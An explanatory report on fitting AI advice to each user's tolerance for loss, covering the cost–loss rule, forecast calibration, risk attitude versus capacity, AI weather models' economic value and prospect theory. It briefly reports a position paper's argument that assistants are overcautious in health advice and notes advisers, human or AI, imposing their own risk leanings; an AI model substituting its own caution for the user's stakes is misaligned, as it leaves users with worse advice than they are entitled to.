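# Fitting AI advice to each user's own tolerance for loss under uncertainty

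## The problem and the ideas it rests on

Advice about an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and what it would mean for the person preparing for it. Weather services, economists and increasingly AI systems supply the probability. What the event would mean differs between users, so an AI assistant that recommends an action needs a way to learn this about each user.

Two fruit growers with neighbouring orchards receive the same forecast for tonight, a 30% chance of frost. Either can protect the crop for $1,000, which is spent whether or not the frost comes. If frost hits an unprotected crop, the first grower loses $6,000 worth of fruit and the second loses $2,000. Under the cost–loss rule, protecting pays on average when the probability of frost is higher than C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss without it. That ratio is about 17% for the first grower and 50% for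 the second, so protecting tonight pays on average only for the first. The same advice can't suit both growers unless the second dislikes gambling enough to pay for protection anyway. That is quite possible, so an assistant would need to know how the second grower feels about risk.

### What a 30% forecast means

A single night can't prove a 30% forecast right or wrong, since either outcome fits it. Only the record can. Collect every night that carried a 30% forecast and count the frosts. If frost came on 30% of those nights, and the match holds in the same way at 10%, 60% and every other value the forecaster uses, the forecasts are calibrated. In symbols, write p for the forecast probability and y for the outcome, with y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration then means

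E[y | p] = p

or, in words, that among all the cases with forecast p, the event happens in a share p of them.

Calibration allows people with different stakes to share one forecast. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. Half of all days carry a 20% chance of rain and half an 80% chance, the forecasts are calibrated, and someone takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50%. She makes the right choice on 80% of days. She could not have done better by changing what she does at either forecast, for instance by also taking the umbrella on the 20% days. The example illustrates an older general result that forecasts are calibrated if and only if nobody who relies on them alone, whatever their preferences, would have gained by swapping one action for another in this way.

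That result holds for thresholds other than 50%. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) describes a forecast user who minds getting soaked three times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. He takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 25%, his threshold probability, and the same calibrated forecasts work for him too.

Whether a miscalibrated forecast harms a user can depend on the probability at which that user changes their decision. Suppose it rains on 45% of the days with a 20% forecast. A person who takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is at least 30% wrongly leaves it at home on those days. A person with a 10% threshold takes it anyway, and one with a 60% threshold would leave it at home even if the forecast were correct, so neither is worse off. When a forecaster has many users with different thresholds, an error at any probability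 could leave some of them much worse off.

Calibration is a fairly modest standard. In a month when frost comes on 30% of nights, a forecaster who announces 30% every evening is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help growers tell which nights are riskier. Real forecasts only come close to perfect calibration, which Bairaktari and colleagues describe as an ideal that nobody reaches in practice.

### What "risk tolerance" lumps together

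Whether a user acts on a forecast depends on the stakes, the user's attitude to risk, and how the user interprets a probability. Writers on finance tend to use "risk tolerance" to cover both stakes and attitude. *Risk Tolerance*, an old entry on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's website for investors, defines the term as an investor's "ability and willingness" to lose money in exchange for greater potential returns. FINRA's *Know Your Risk Tolerance* (2024), a guide from the body that oversees American brokers, uses the phrase "willing and able". *How to Determine Your Investment Risk Tolerance* (2026), a guide from the news outlet WTOP, adds the need to take risk to reach a goal.

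However, a person's willingness to take risks can be high while her ability to bear losses is low, or the reverse. Risk tolerance, in the narrower sense worth keeping, is how much risk she is willing to take. Risk capacity is how much loss her circumstances allow her to bear. The first grower might happily leave her fruit to chance on a 30% night, but if losing the crop would make her miss a loan payment due at harvest, her capacity is low.

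Capacity for loss depends on what is at stake. Losing six thousand dollars of fruit is worse for a grower who would also lose the orchard than for one with savings, so measuring L in dollars can understate what is at risk. In a paper on the subject, the pensions company Standard Life quotes the British regulator's definition of capacity for loss as how far a client could absorb a fall in the value of the investment. Standard Life uses the client's answers to determine attitude and leaves the adviser to judge capacity.

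Britain's financial regulator, now the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found in 2011 that most advisers considered a customer's attitude to risk, but many failed to take proper account of capacity for loss. In its 2024 review of retirement income advice, the FCA still found risk profiles that left out capacity. A single "risk tolerance" score makes this omission easy to miss, and auditors have found that AI financial advisers rely heavily on a single answer about risk tolerance.

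Two people can agree on the value and probability of each outcome and still choose differently because they have different attitudes to risk. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one. Both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant, and both are certain of getting one at the dull restaurant. Nate tries the fashionable restaurant, while Kate chooses the dull one. Kate is risk averse, meaning she prefers a sure result to a gamble with the same average result (here, even to one with a better average). The National Research Council's *Uncertainty in Decision Making* (2006), a chapter of advice to the US weather service, gives a simpler example, in which a risk-averse person takes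 a certain $10 over a 50% chance of $20.

Loss aversion is a different trait, in which a person gives losses more weight than gains of the same size. Losing $20 hurts them a good deal more than winning $20 pleases them.

The National Research Council reports that when every option is a loss, most people prefer to gamble. They would rather take a 50% chance of losing $200 than lose $100 for certain. Protecting an orchard from frost is a similar choice between spending $1,000 for certain and risking a larger loss. A grower who is cautious about gains may therefore leave the crop unprotected, and his choice may depend on whether he sees the $1,000 as a loss or as an ordinary running cost. An assistant that asked him about lottery prizes and applied his answer to frost could conclude that he prefers to avoid the risk when he would rather take it.

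People can also misunderstand the probability itself. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that phrase means. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this meaning, but only a third to a fifth of the people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time, which treats rain as certain and only its timing as unknown. A grower who reads a 30% frost forecast that way expects three hours of frost in a ten-hour night, so his stakes and tolerance for loss won't explain what he does next.

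The same survey asked how likely rain would have to be for people to take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 55.9% among those who understood the forecast as meteorologists do, 53.5% among those who thought it meant rain for 30% of the time, and 50.6% among those who thought it meant rain in 30% of the region. Misreading the forecast therefore made only a small difference to the stated thresholds. But taking an umbrella is a low-stakes decision, and an assistant that asks a user for a threshold can't tell from the answer alone how much it reflects the stakes, the user's attitude to risk or a misunderstanding of the probability.

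### From forecast to action

Advice starts with a forecast, which is combined with the user's stakes and then their attitude to risk to produce a recommendation. The user then decides what to do. Failures at different steps look alike from outside because only the result is visible, such as a frozen crop or a wasted thousand dollars.

The problem can start with the forecast, which may be badly calibrated or may never reach the user. Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, from the German weather service and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, write that modern systems produce reliable probabilities but that outside users rarely see them, partly because forecasters worry about explaining probabilities to lay people. When a forecast is only partially calibrated, *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) advises the user to consider every outcome distribution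 that fits both the forecast and whatever guarantee comes with it, rather than act as if the forecast were true, and to be more conservative the wider that set is.

A model gets the stakes wrong because the user hasn't mentioned them. The question "Should I protect tonight?" leaves out the potential loss, L. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) points out that language models never observe a user's true preferences and instead use the prompt, earlier context, past behaviour and any available demographic details as stand-ins. A model that assumes a typical orchard gives the worst advice to growers who aren't typical. Some users are very far from typical. The National Research Council mentions road agencies that will treat the roads at any chance of precipitation because the consequences of leaving them untreated are so severe.

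Attitude to risk is harder still, and human advisers have a discouraging record. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, cites numerous studies in which doctors' own attitudes to risk affected their clinical decisions, when ideally the patients' attitudes would have guided them. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), quotes a meta-analysis which found that people's predictions of what others would choose had little to do with what they then chose for them. Knowing someone's attitude and using it are evidently separate skills, and an assistant could have one without the other.

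When an assistant makes a recommendation, it may add its own leaning toward or away from risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that certain models have stable attitudes to risk, and *Position* (2025) argues that assistants are too cautious when giving health advice.

Good advice can also fail because the user can't follow it. In 2006, according to the National Research Council, the law barred the US Army Corps of Engineers from basing reservoir decisions on forecasts, and land use and fixed operating rules often left flood managers no choice. If the assistant shows the user a probability, the user may also misread it. If the assistant only says "protect", the user has no probability to misread but can't see how the assistant reached its advice.

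### Whose threshold

An assistant that answers only "protect" or "don't protect" must compare a probability with some threshold. If that threshold isn't the user's, it is another person's or an average over many people that may fit none of them. For example, an assistant that assumed the two growers' average loss of $4,000 would have the wrong L for both.

Journalists were turning probabilities into definite predictions long before language models. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that the media in his country abhor uncertain predictions, so journalists turn a percentage into "it will rain" or "it will not rain". Every reader then gets the journalist's threshold for how likely rain must be before it is predicted. Many users want this done for them. The National Research Council found that clients of one private forecasting company often asked what the forecaster would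 do in their situation, a question that makes sense only if the forecaster knows that situation.

Fitting advice to a user's tolerance for loss is a problem of alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as the people they serve would want. An assistant can forecast accurately and share its user's goals, yet still recommend something the user would reject because their attitudes to risk differ. Clatterbuck and colleagues call risk attitude an underappreciated part of alignment and offer two models of the relationship between assistant and user. In one, the assistant is a proxy and should copy its user's attitude to risk; in the other, it is an off-the-shelf tool and should have an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits. It is often unclear which model applies. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the uncertainty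 about whom an artificial agent is deciding for.

Philosophers disagree about how far someone choosing for another person should defer to that person's attitude to risk. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes three positions. The chooser may use any reasonable attitude, including her own; she must use one particular attitude, such as neutrality or strong caution; or she must adopt the attitude of the person affected. Makins argues that doctors should defer to their patients' attitudes to risk. Doctors already defer to patients about which outcomes are good, to respect their autonomy and because people's preferences are a fair guide to their well-being, and he thinks both reasons also apply to risk.

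The main objection to fitting advice to a user's attitude to risk is that the attitude may be only a method of getting what the user wants, and possibly a poor one. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a saver who always makes the safe choice will very probably retire with much less. They also describe a financial adviser who secretly gambles a cautious client's savings and wins. The client has lost something only if she minded the exposure to risk itself, rather than using caution just as a method. A further difficulty for Makins is the patient who always plays safe but wishes he didn't. Makins proposes following the attitude a person endorses on reflection. That seems right, but it is hard for an assistant that learns from behaviour, because the patient's choices show his caution but not his regret.

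Even if an adviser may overrule a client's attitude to risk, the adviser still has to know that a frost costs one grower $6,000 and the other $2,000. The case for fitting advice to C and L is therefore stronger than the case for fitting it to attitude, and an assistant could do the first without deciding whether to do the second.

In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen describes a rule other philosophers have proposed, which is to defer to people's risk attitudes where possible and choose cautiously when nobody knows them. His own objection is to extending the rule to future people. Here, choosing cautiously would cost the second grower a thousand dollars each time.

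The alternative is to ask users directly. In 2006 the National Research Council imagined a forecast website that might ask visitors two or three simple questions about their purpose, then give them a matching version of the forecast. *Position* objects, on grounds of privacy and autonomy, to handing over mental health, criminal and financial details to personalize AI advice. That objection has little force against asking a grower for C and L, two dollar figures about one crop, but much more against asking about capacity for loss, because an honest answer includes debts and savings.

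## The cost–loss rule for acting on a forecast

The two growers' thresholds of 17% and 50% come from a table of each grower's possible costs on a given night.

| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | C | C |
| Don't protect | L | 0 |

Protecting costs C in any weather. Not protecting costs L if frost comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages pL over many nights with a frost probability of p. Protecting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than pL. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule, which is to act when

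p > C/L

On a night with a 30% chance of damage, leaving the crop unprotected costs the first grower an average of 0.3 × $6,000 = $1,800 and the second $600, so only the first should spend $1,000 on protection.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces the cost–loss model to Ångström's work in 1922. In 1952 the meteorologist J. C. Thompson wrote about the practical shortcomings of yes/no forecasts, and in 1955 he and Glenn Brier showed that following the rule minimises a user's long-run expense. Allan Murphy analysed the model further from the 1960s on.

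Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, identifies the threshold built into a yes/no forecast. He assumes that the forecaster announces whichever outcome is more likely. "Frost" therefore means a probability above 50%, and anyone who acts on the announcement uses a 50% threshold. That happens to suit the second grower. But on a night with a 30% chance of frost, the first grower gets a forecast of "no frost" and loses $6,000 if he relies on it and frost comes.

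Real users often need much lower thresholds than either grower. The few estimates of C/L that Richardson collects are 0.02 to 0.05 for orchardists, 0.03 for raisin drying, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. He cautions that little is known about real costs and losses, but low ratios seem more common than high ones.

### What the rule assumes

The NOAA page *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* presents a simple cost–loss model as generally fitting most cases after some simplifications. These simplifications matter for advice because a user may not think to mention facts that make them invalid.

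The table has two rows, so it fits a grower who can either switch on the heaters or leave them off. With more options, such as heating half the orchard, the grower works out the average cost of each and picks the cheapest.

The table also assumes that protection always works. Suppose the heaters save only a share s of the fruit that frost would otherwise destroy. Protecting then costs C + p(1 − s)L on average, which is less than pL only when p > C/(sL). If the first grower's heaters save half her crop, her threshold doubles to 33%, and she should leave them off on a 30% night. An assistant that asked her only for C and L would wrongly advise her to run them.

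The rule minimizes average monetary cost, but some users care about more than the average. Carter notes that an operator who has little capital and wants to avoid a run of losses would generally protect more often than someone following the rule. A user who dislikes risk for its own sake may also have a threshold that differs from C/L.

Finally, the rule treats p as the true probability, so it needs calibrated forecasts. Richardson's remedy for uncalibrated forecasts is to relabel the probabilities using the past record. If frost has occurred on 25% of the nights with a 15% forecast, later 15% forecasts are relabeled as 25%, and each user can compare that figure directly with their own ratio.

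The basic model also leaves out time. A grower who can still act this evening might do better to wait for the evening forecast, even if acting late costs more. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the model to this case, using the example of an outdoor event planned for Saturday. The organizer can cancel on Thursday for a small fee, or wait for Friday's better forecast and risk paying a larger fee.

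Write C₂ for the cost of acting now and C₁ for the higher cost of acting later. If the user waits, they will act later only if the new forecast is above C₁/L. Let q be the probability, judged now, that it will be, and let b be the probability of bad weather if it isn't. Waiting then costs, on average,

qC₁ + (1 − q)bL

and the user should act now only if C₂ is less than that.

Suppose the first grower can protect her crop for $1,000 this afternoon or $1,500 this evening, and the forecast is now 30%. By evening it will be either 55% or 5%, with equal probability. Her evening threshold is $1,500/$6,000, or 25%, so she will protect only if the forecast rises. Waiting costs 0.5 × $1,500 + 0.5 × 0.05 × $6,000 = $900 on average. That is $100 less than protecting now, even though 30% is well above her basic threshold of 17%.

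Jewson and colleagues tested their method on a long series of synthetic temperature forecasts, where it led to better decisions than three simpler schemes. But to use it, an assistant needs to know how much the forecast is likely to change, which a probability of frost doesn't show.

### What a forecast is worth to each user

The same forecast can save one user a lot of money and another very little. Relative economic value measures this as a share of what a perfect forecast would save. The comparison starts from a user who has no forecast and knows only how often frost comes, a frequency written o. Such a user picks the cheaper of two habits, protecting every night at a cost of C or never protecting at an average cost of oL. A user with perfect forecasts protects only on frost nights and pays oC on average. The value of a real forecast is then

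V = (cost without a forecast − cost with the forecast) / (cost without a forecast − cost with a perfect forecast)

A perfect forecast has a value of 1. A forecast has a value of 0 if following it costs the user as much on average as always acting or never acting, whichever is cheaper, and a negative value if following it costs more.

Suppose frost comes on 20% of nights, and a yes/no forecast catches 80% of the frosts (its hit rate) and gives false alarms on 10% of the frost-free nights (its false alarm rate). Warnings then come on 24% of nights (16% with frost and 8% without), and frost comes without warning on another 4%. The false alarm ratio differs from the false alarm rate because it is the share of warnings that no frost follows, which here is 8/24, or one third.

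| Average cost per night | First grower | Second grower |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | $1,000 (always protects) | $400 (never protects) |
| Yes/no forecast | $480 | $320 |
| Perfect forecast | $200 | $200 |
| Relative economic value | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The first grower's $480 average comes from spending $1,000 on the 24% of nights with a warning and losing $6,000 on the 4% with a frost but no warning. She saves $520 of a possible $800. The second grower saves $80 of a possible $200.

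Richardson gives the general formula. With H for the hit rate, F for the false alarm rate and α for C/L,

V = [min(α, o) − F(1 − o)α + Ho(1 − α) − o] / [min(α, o) − oα]

The value is highest for a user whose ratio equals the frequency of the event, where it equals H − F, or 0.7 in this example. It falls to zero at ratios of about 0.05 and 0.67, which are the probabilities of frost after a "no" (4 nights in 76) and after a "yes" (16 in 24). The forecast is no use to anyone outside that range, because a user with a ratio below 0.05 should protect the crop every night and one with a ratio above 0.67 should never protect it.

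Probabilities help more people because each user can choose how likely an event must be before they act. Forecasters usually get probabilities from an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions or use slightly different versions of the model. If 15 of 50 forecasts predict frost, the probability is 30%. Richardson compared a single forecast with an ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), using five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain in the winter of 2001–02. Users with a cost–loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of a perfect forecast's value from the single forecast, while those below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. The ensemble was worth more to all users and had value over a much wider range of ratios. Much of this benefit disappeared when Richardson applied one threshold to all users, whether 20%, 50% or 80%, instead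 of letting each use their own.

An overall score can hide such differences between users. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It can be converted into a measure of improvement over knowing only the event's frequency. This measure equals the overall value of the forecasts to users whose cost–loss ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The ECMWF ensemble scored only 0.06 on it for heavy rain, which fell on 2% of occasions, but the users who gained most, all with low ratios, got about 60% of the value of a perfect forecast. If low ratios are as common as Richardson suspects, the forecast was much more useful than its score suggests.

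### Value curves for AI weather models

Developers of AI weather models now publish the same curves. Aardvark Weather, a model that forecasts directly from raw observations, originally produced a single forecast without probabilities. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026) added randomness to two parts of the model to make an ensemble of 49. They measured its value for predicting temperatures, winds and pressures above the local 90th percentile or below the 10th.

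One day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, and the ensemble for ratios between 0.01 and 0.89. Both growers in the example fall inside the narrower range. Richardson's orchardists, at 0.02 to 0.05, fall below it, so only the ensemble would help them. Ten days ahead, the single forecast gave users at most 7% of the value of a perfect forecast, and the ensemble gave them at most 32%.

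An ensemble doesn't help every user, though. For strong winds at weather stations one day ahead, the single forecast had value for cost–loss ratios from 0.08 to 0.28 and the ensemble for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, so a user at 0.27 was better off with the single forecast. At lead times of a week or more, neither had value for strong winds. Almeida and colleagues found that their ensemble is still less accurate than ECMWF's at every lead time.

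The best AI model also depends on the user. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, compared their model, GEM-2, with ECMWF's ensemble and Google DeepMind's FGN. GEM-2 had the most value for short-range temperature forecasts and, at most ranges, for daily highs. FGN was better at one and two weeks ahead, especially for wind, rain and air pressure patterns. For wind, rain and pressure patterns, all the models provided little if any value to users with cost–loss ratios below 0.01.

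Rauba and colleagues describe users with such low ratios as extremely risk-averse, but a ratio this low can result from high stakes alone. Someone who can prevent a $100,000 loss for $500 should act once the probability of that loss exceeds 0.5%, even if they care only about the average cost. An assistant that mistook their low threshold for a cautious temperament might give them overcautious advice about everything else.

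Users with low cost–loss ratios can gain the most from better models. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, which introduced FGN, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) compared its forecasts of where tropical cyclones would go with those of GenCast, Google DeepMind's previous model. FGN was more valuable at almost every ratio for which either forecast was useful. The improvement was greatest at low ratios and longer ranges, which Alet and colleagues consider the most relevant to cyclone preparations.

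The size of an ensemble limits how well it can serve users with low cost–loss ratios. With 49 forecasts, the smallest probability above zero is about 2%, so users with thresholds of 0.5% and 2% would act on the same nights. Richardson calculated that for an event that occurs 1% of the time, ensembles of several hundred forecasts could still benefit users with low ratios. For less extreme events, the extra forecasts may add little. Rauba and colleagues found almost no difference in score between ensembles of 52 and 200 for forecasts of the top or bottom 5% of conditions.

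### What a wrong threshold costs

An assistant that doesn't know a user's ratio may pick a threshold that is too high or too low. The following calculation of the resulting excess cost is this report's own. Suppose the assistant uses a threshold t that is higher than the user's C/L. Its advice is wrong only when the forecast falls between the two. On those nights the user goes unprotected and pays pL on average instead of C, so the excess is pL − C. If forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average over all nights is

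∫ (pL − C) dp, from p = C/L to p = t, = L(t − C/L)²/2

If t is too low, the user pays for protection on nights when it isn't worth the cost, and the formula is the same. Roulston and Smith's model of how people respond to warnings, in *The boy who cried wolf*, also averages a user's cost over the distribution of forecasts.

For the first grower, a 50% threshold has an excess cost of $6,000 × (1/3)²/2, or about $333 a night. It raises her average nightly cost from $917 with the right threshold to $1,250. Ignoring the forecast and protecting every night would cost her $1,000, so an assistant with perfectly calibrated forecasts and a 50% threshold would leave her worse off than having no assistant.

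The excess cost grows with the square of the error in the threshold, so halving the error cuts the cost to a quarter, and even a rough estimate of a user's potential loss is much better than none. An assistant that assumed the growers' average loss of $4,000 would use a 25% threshold for both, which would cost the first grower about $21 extra a night and the second about $63.

An even spread of forecasts is unrealistic for frost because it implies frost on half of all nights. If low forecasts are more common than high ones, so that frost comes on 20% of nights (a density of 4(1 − p)³), the 50% threshold costs the first grower about $320 a night, almost the same as before. If frost comes on only 5% of nights (a density of 19(1 − p)¹⁸), it costs her about $8, because few forecasts fall between 17% and 50%. But even when frost is that rare, the 50% threshold would cost a grower with the same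 $1,000 cost and a ratio of 0.03, like Richardson's orchardists, about $900 a night, because many forecasts would fall between 3% and 50% and the loss on an unprotected crop would be over $33,000.

The choice of rule mattered less in Carter's data from 1965–66. He applied a table of aviation costs to five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle and expressed each result as a percentage of the losses that protection could prevent. Choosing the action with the lowest average cost, given the probabilities, cost 10.3%, while acting on the most likely category cost 10.9%. Even perfect forecasts would have cost 7.8%. Preparing for weather one category worse than the forecast, as a precaution, cost the most, at 13.2%. Using the probabilities probably gained so little because forecasts for only five hours ahead are often nearly certain.

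### Why a more accurate forecast can lead to worse decisions

Accuracy helps a user only where it could change what they do. Suppose a season has equal numbers of nights with an 8%, 24%, 40% and 64% chance of frost. Anna, a forecaster, can't tell the first two kinds of night apart and gives 16% for both. Ben, another forecaster, can't tell the last two apart and gives 52% for both. Both are calibrated, but Anna has the better Brier score because the probabilities she confuses are closer together.

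The first grower should nevertheless listen to Ben. With Anna's forecasts she leaves her crop unprotected on the 24% nights, which costs her an extra $110 a night averaged over the season. Ben's mistake doesn't affect her, since she protects at both 40% and 64%. The second grower should listen to Anna. With Ben's forecasts he protects needlessly on the 40% nights, which costs him an average of $50 a night.

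Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, looked for this effect in real forecasts. They tested for decision calibration, which requires that the cost a user expects after choosing the best action according to the forecast match the cost they actually pay. The difference is the cost gap. When the forecast gives a 30% chance of frost, the second grower leaves his crop unprotected and expects to lose $600 on average. If frost comes on 45% of such nights, he loses $900 on average, so the gap is $300. He has still made the right choice, because 45% is below his threshold, but he may not have set aside enough money. Relative economic value doesn't capture this kind of error. Decision calibration also works with more than two actions and with costs that vary with the severity of the weather.

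Raeth and Ludwig compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model, using 50 forecasts from each for every day of 2021, up to 15 days ahead. The three tasks, all set in Europe, were protecting crops from frost, protecting people from heat and deciding how much wind power to promise to the grid. In the frost task, they varied the temperature that kills the crop from −4°C to 4°C. They also varied the cost of failing to protect relative to the cost of protecting needlessly, which has the same effect as varying C/L.

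On a standard measure of accuracy, the two models' temperature forecasts were about equally good 15 days ahead, but they would have led to different costs for growers. For hardy crops, which only severe cold damages, a grower who used the AI model would have paid up to 15% less than one who used ECMWF's. For sensitive crops, the grower using the AI model would have paid up to 11% more. In the heat task, ten days ahead, the AI model led to costs up to 9% lower when only very high temperatures were dangerous. The standard measure doesn't capture these differences because it covers the whole range of temperatures, while a grower's decision depends on the forecast near the temperature that kills the crop.

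The wind task fits this explanation. The operator chooses among 11 actions that together cover the full range of output, so errors matter anywhere in that range, and the two models led to similar costs.

These differences in cost are better evidence than the cost gaps that Raeth and Ludwig emphasize. They calculated a gap for each forecast before averaging, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel out. But each night either has frost or doesn't, so even a perfectly calibrated 30% forecast leaves the second grower with a gap of $600 on a frost-free night and $1,400 on a frosty one. The average gap therefore reflects ordinary uncertainty as well as poor calibration. The cost comparison also has a weakness, because the study checked each model against a different weather record, which may explain some of the difference.

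Raeth and Ludwig also had to invent the costs in all three tasks, because they searched for weather decisions with published cost functions and found none. They suggest that real cost functions are often too commercially or politically sensitive to publish.

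## Theory for users who dislike risk or ignore false alarms

Under the cost–loss rule, a $6,000 loss is exactly six times as bad as a $1,000 expense. For a grower whose total wealth is $10,000, it is probably much more than six times as bad. Economists account for this with a utility function, u, which assigns a value to each level of wealth a person might end up with.

A grower with wealth w who protects her crop ends the night with w − C in any weather. If she leaves it unprotected, she ends with w − L if frost comes and w if it doesn't. Protecting gives her more utility on average when

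u(w − C) > p·u(w − L) + (1 − p)·u(w)

which rearranges to

p > [u(w) − u(w − C)] / [u(w) − u(w − L)]

The numerator is the utility she loses by paying for protection, and the denominator is the utility she would lose to a frost. If her utility rises linearly with wealth, the fraction is just C/L. If she is risk-averse, her utility curve flattens as wealth rises, so each dollar she loses hurts more than the one before. The large loss then counts for more relative to the small cost, and her threshold drops below C/L.

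A common choice is logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, under which losing a tenth of one's wealth is equally bad for rich and poor. If the first grower has $10,000, the threshold is ln(10/9)/ln(10/4), or about 11.5%. With $100,000, it is 16.2%, close to the basic rule's 16.7%. The table also includes a more cautious grower, whose utility is −1/w².

| First grower's threshold | Wealth of $10,000 | Wealth of $100,000 |
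|---|---|---|
| Risk neutral | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Logarithmic utility | 11.5% | 16.2% |
| Utility of −1/w² | 4.5% | 15.4% |

The value of w represents the user's capacity for loss, and the shape of the curve represents their attitude to risk. Attitude matters more when capacity is low. Going from neutral to very cautious lowers the poorer grower's threshold by 12 percentage points, but the richer grower's by just over one. If a user can easily absorb the loss, an assistant can use C/L and hardly needs to ask about attitude. The relevant w is what the grower can draw on, so an orchard she can't sell before the loan payment falls due adds little to it.

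The second grower, who stands to lose only $2,000, would have to be poor or extremely cautious to protect his crop on a night with a 30% chance of frost. With logarithmic utility and $10,000 in wealth, his threshold for protecting is 47%. It falls to 30% only if his wealth is about $2,400, most of which he would lose in a frost.

### Caution doesn't always mean more protection

These results assume that the heaters always work. Suppose instead that they prevent half the damage on average, as in the case where the first grower's basic threshold was 33%. They could save half the crop every frosty night, or all of it on half of those nights and none on the rest, and a risk-neutral grower has no reason to prefer one to the other.

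For the very cautious grower with $10,000, the threshold depends heavily on how reliable the heaters are. If they reliably save half the crop, her threshold is about 6%. If they fail completely half the time, it is about 75%, because she could pay for the heaters and still lose the crop, which is the worst outcome. An assistant that recommended the heaters just because she is cautious would advise her badly in the second case.

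### Prospect theory

Utility theory describes how a consistent person would choose, whereas Tversky and Kahneman developed prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and give each probability a weight that differs from the probability itself.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these effects from the choices of 25 graduate students between gambles and sure amounts of money. The typical student found a 5% chance of losing $100 about as bad as losing $8 for certain, and a 95% chance about as bad as losing $84. The students were risk averse about unlikely losses and risk seeking about likely ones. The pattern reversed for gains, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four tendencies.

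With the median estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x has a value of −2.25·x^0.88. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. The exponent of 0.88 means that each further dollar matters a little less than the one before, for losses as well as gains. The weight on a loss with probability p is

π(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

Both of the first grower's bad outcomes, paying for protection and losing the crop, are losses from where she stands this evening. She protects when

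π(p) × 2.25 × 6,000^0.88 > 2.25 × 1,000^0.88

The 2.25 appears on both sides and cancels, so loss aversion has no effect on her decision. The condition reduces to π(p) > (1/6)^0.88, or about 21%. If she weighted probabilities at their actual values, her threshold would be this 21%, which is higher than C/L because the curvature makes a $6,000 loss less than six times as bad as a $1,000 one. But she gives a 14% probability a weight of about 21%, so her threshold is about 14%.

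For the second grower, both effects raise the threshold. Curvature raises it from 50% to 54%, and probability weighting raises it further to 64% because people underweight middling and high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman give the same figure for a smaller version of his choice, in which a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200.

Loss aversion affects the choice again if the reference point moves. Suppose the first grower runs the heaters on most cold nights and thinks of the $1,000 as an ordinary running cost. Protecting then feels like no change, while leaving the heaters off feels like gaining $1,000 if there is no frost and losing $5,000 if there is. With the same estimates (and Tversky and Kahneman's slightly different weights for gains), her threshold falls to about 3.5%, even though her orchard, her wealth and the forecast are unchanged. *Can reference-dependent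 loss aversion explain choice behaviour?* (Rodríguez Puerta and Pinto Prades, 2025) presents a model built on loss aversion alone, in which the reference point also matters. The model reduces to comparing averages when the reference point is the same for every choice.

An assistant therefore can't always infer from one stated threshold what advice a user needs on the next decision. A threshold of 14% fits both a grower who follows prospect theory and one with logarithmic utility and wealth of about $16,500. In the second grower's position, however, their thresholds would be 64% and 48%, respectively.

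The estimates also need some caution. Tversky and Kahneman found that their weighting formula fits well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, but they warn that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Orchardists with a ratio of 0.03 make their decisions in that very small range. Pannell Discussions' *424. Risk aversion versus loss aversion, part 2* (2024), a post on an agricultural economics blog, raises the question of whether a theory that does well in experiments also describes how people run a large commercial farm. The post suggests that agricultural economists have mostly kept the older utility theory, partly because it is easier to build into their models.

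### Which departures from the average should advice respect?

An assistant that knew all this about the first grower could advise her to protect at 17%, 14%, 11.5% or 3.5%. The right threshold depends on which of her departures from average cost are preferences and which are mistakes. The National Academies separate the descriptive question of how people decide under uncertainty from the prescriptive question of how they should decide, but an adviser has to answer both.

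The least controversial departure comes from wealth, because a rule that ignored wealth would leave out part of the stakes. Almost nobody thinks advice should correct this departure.

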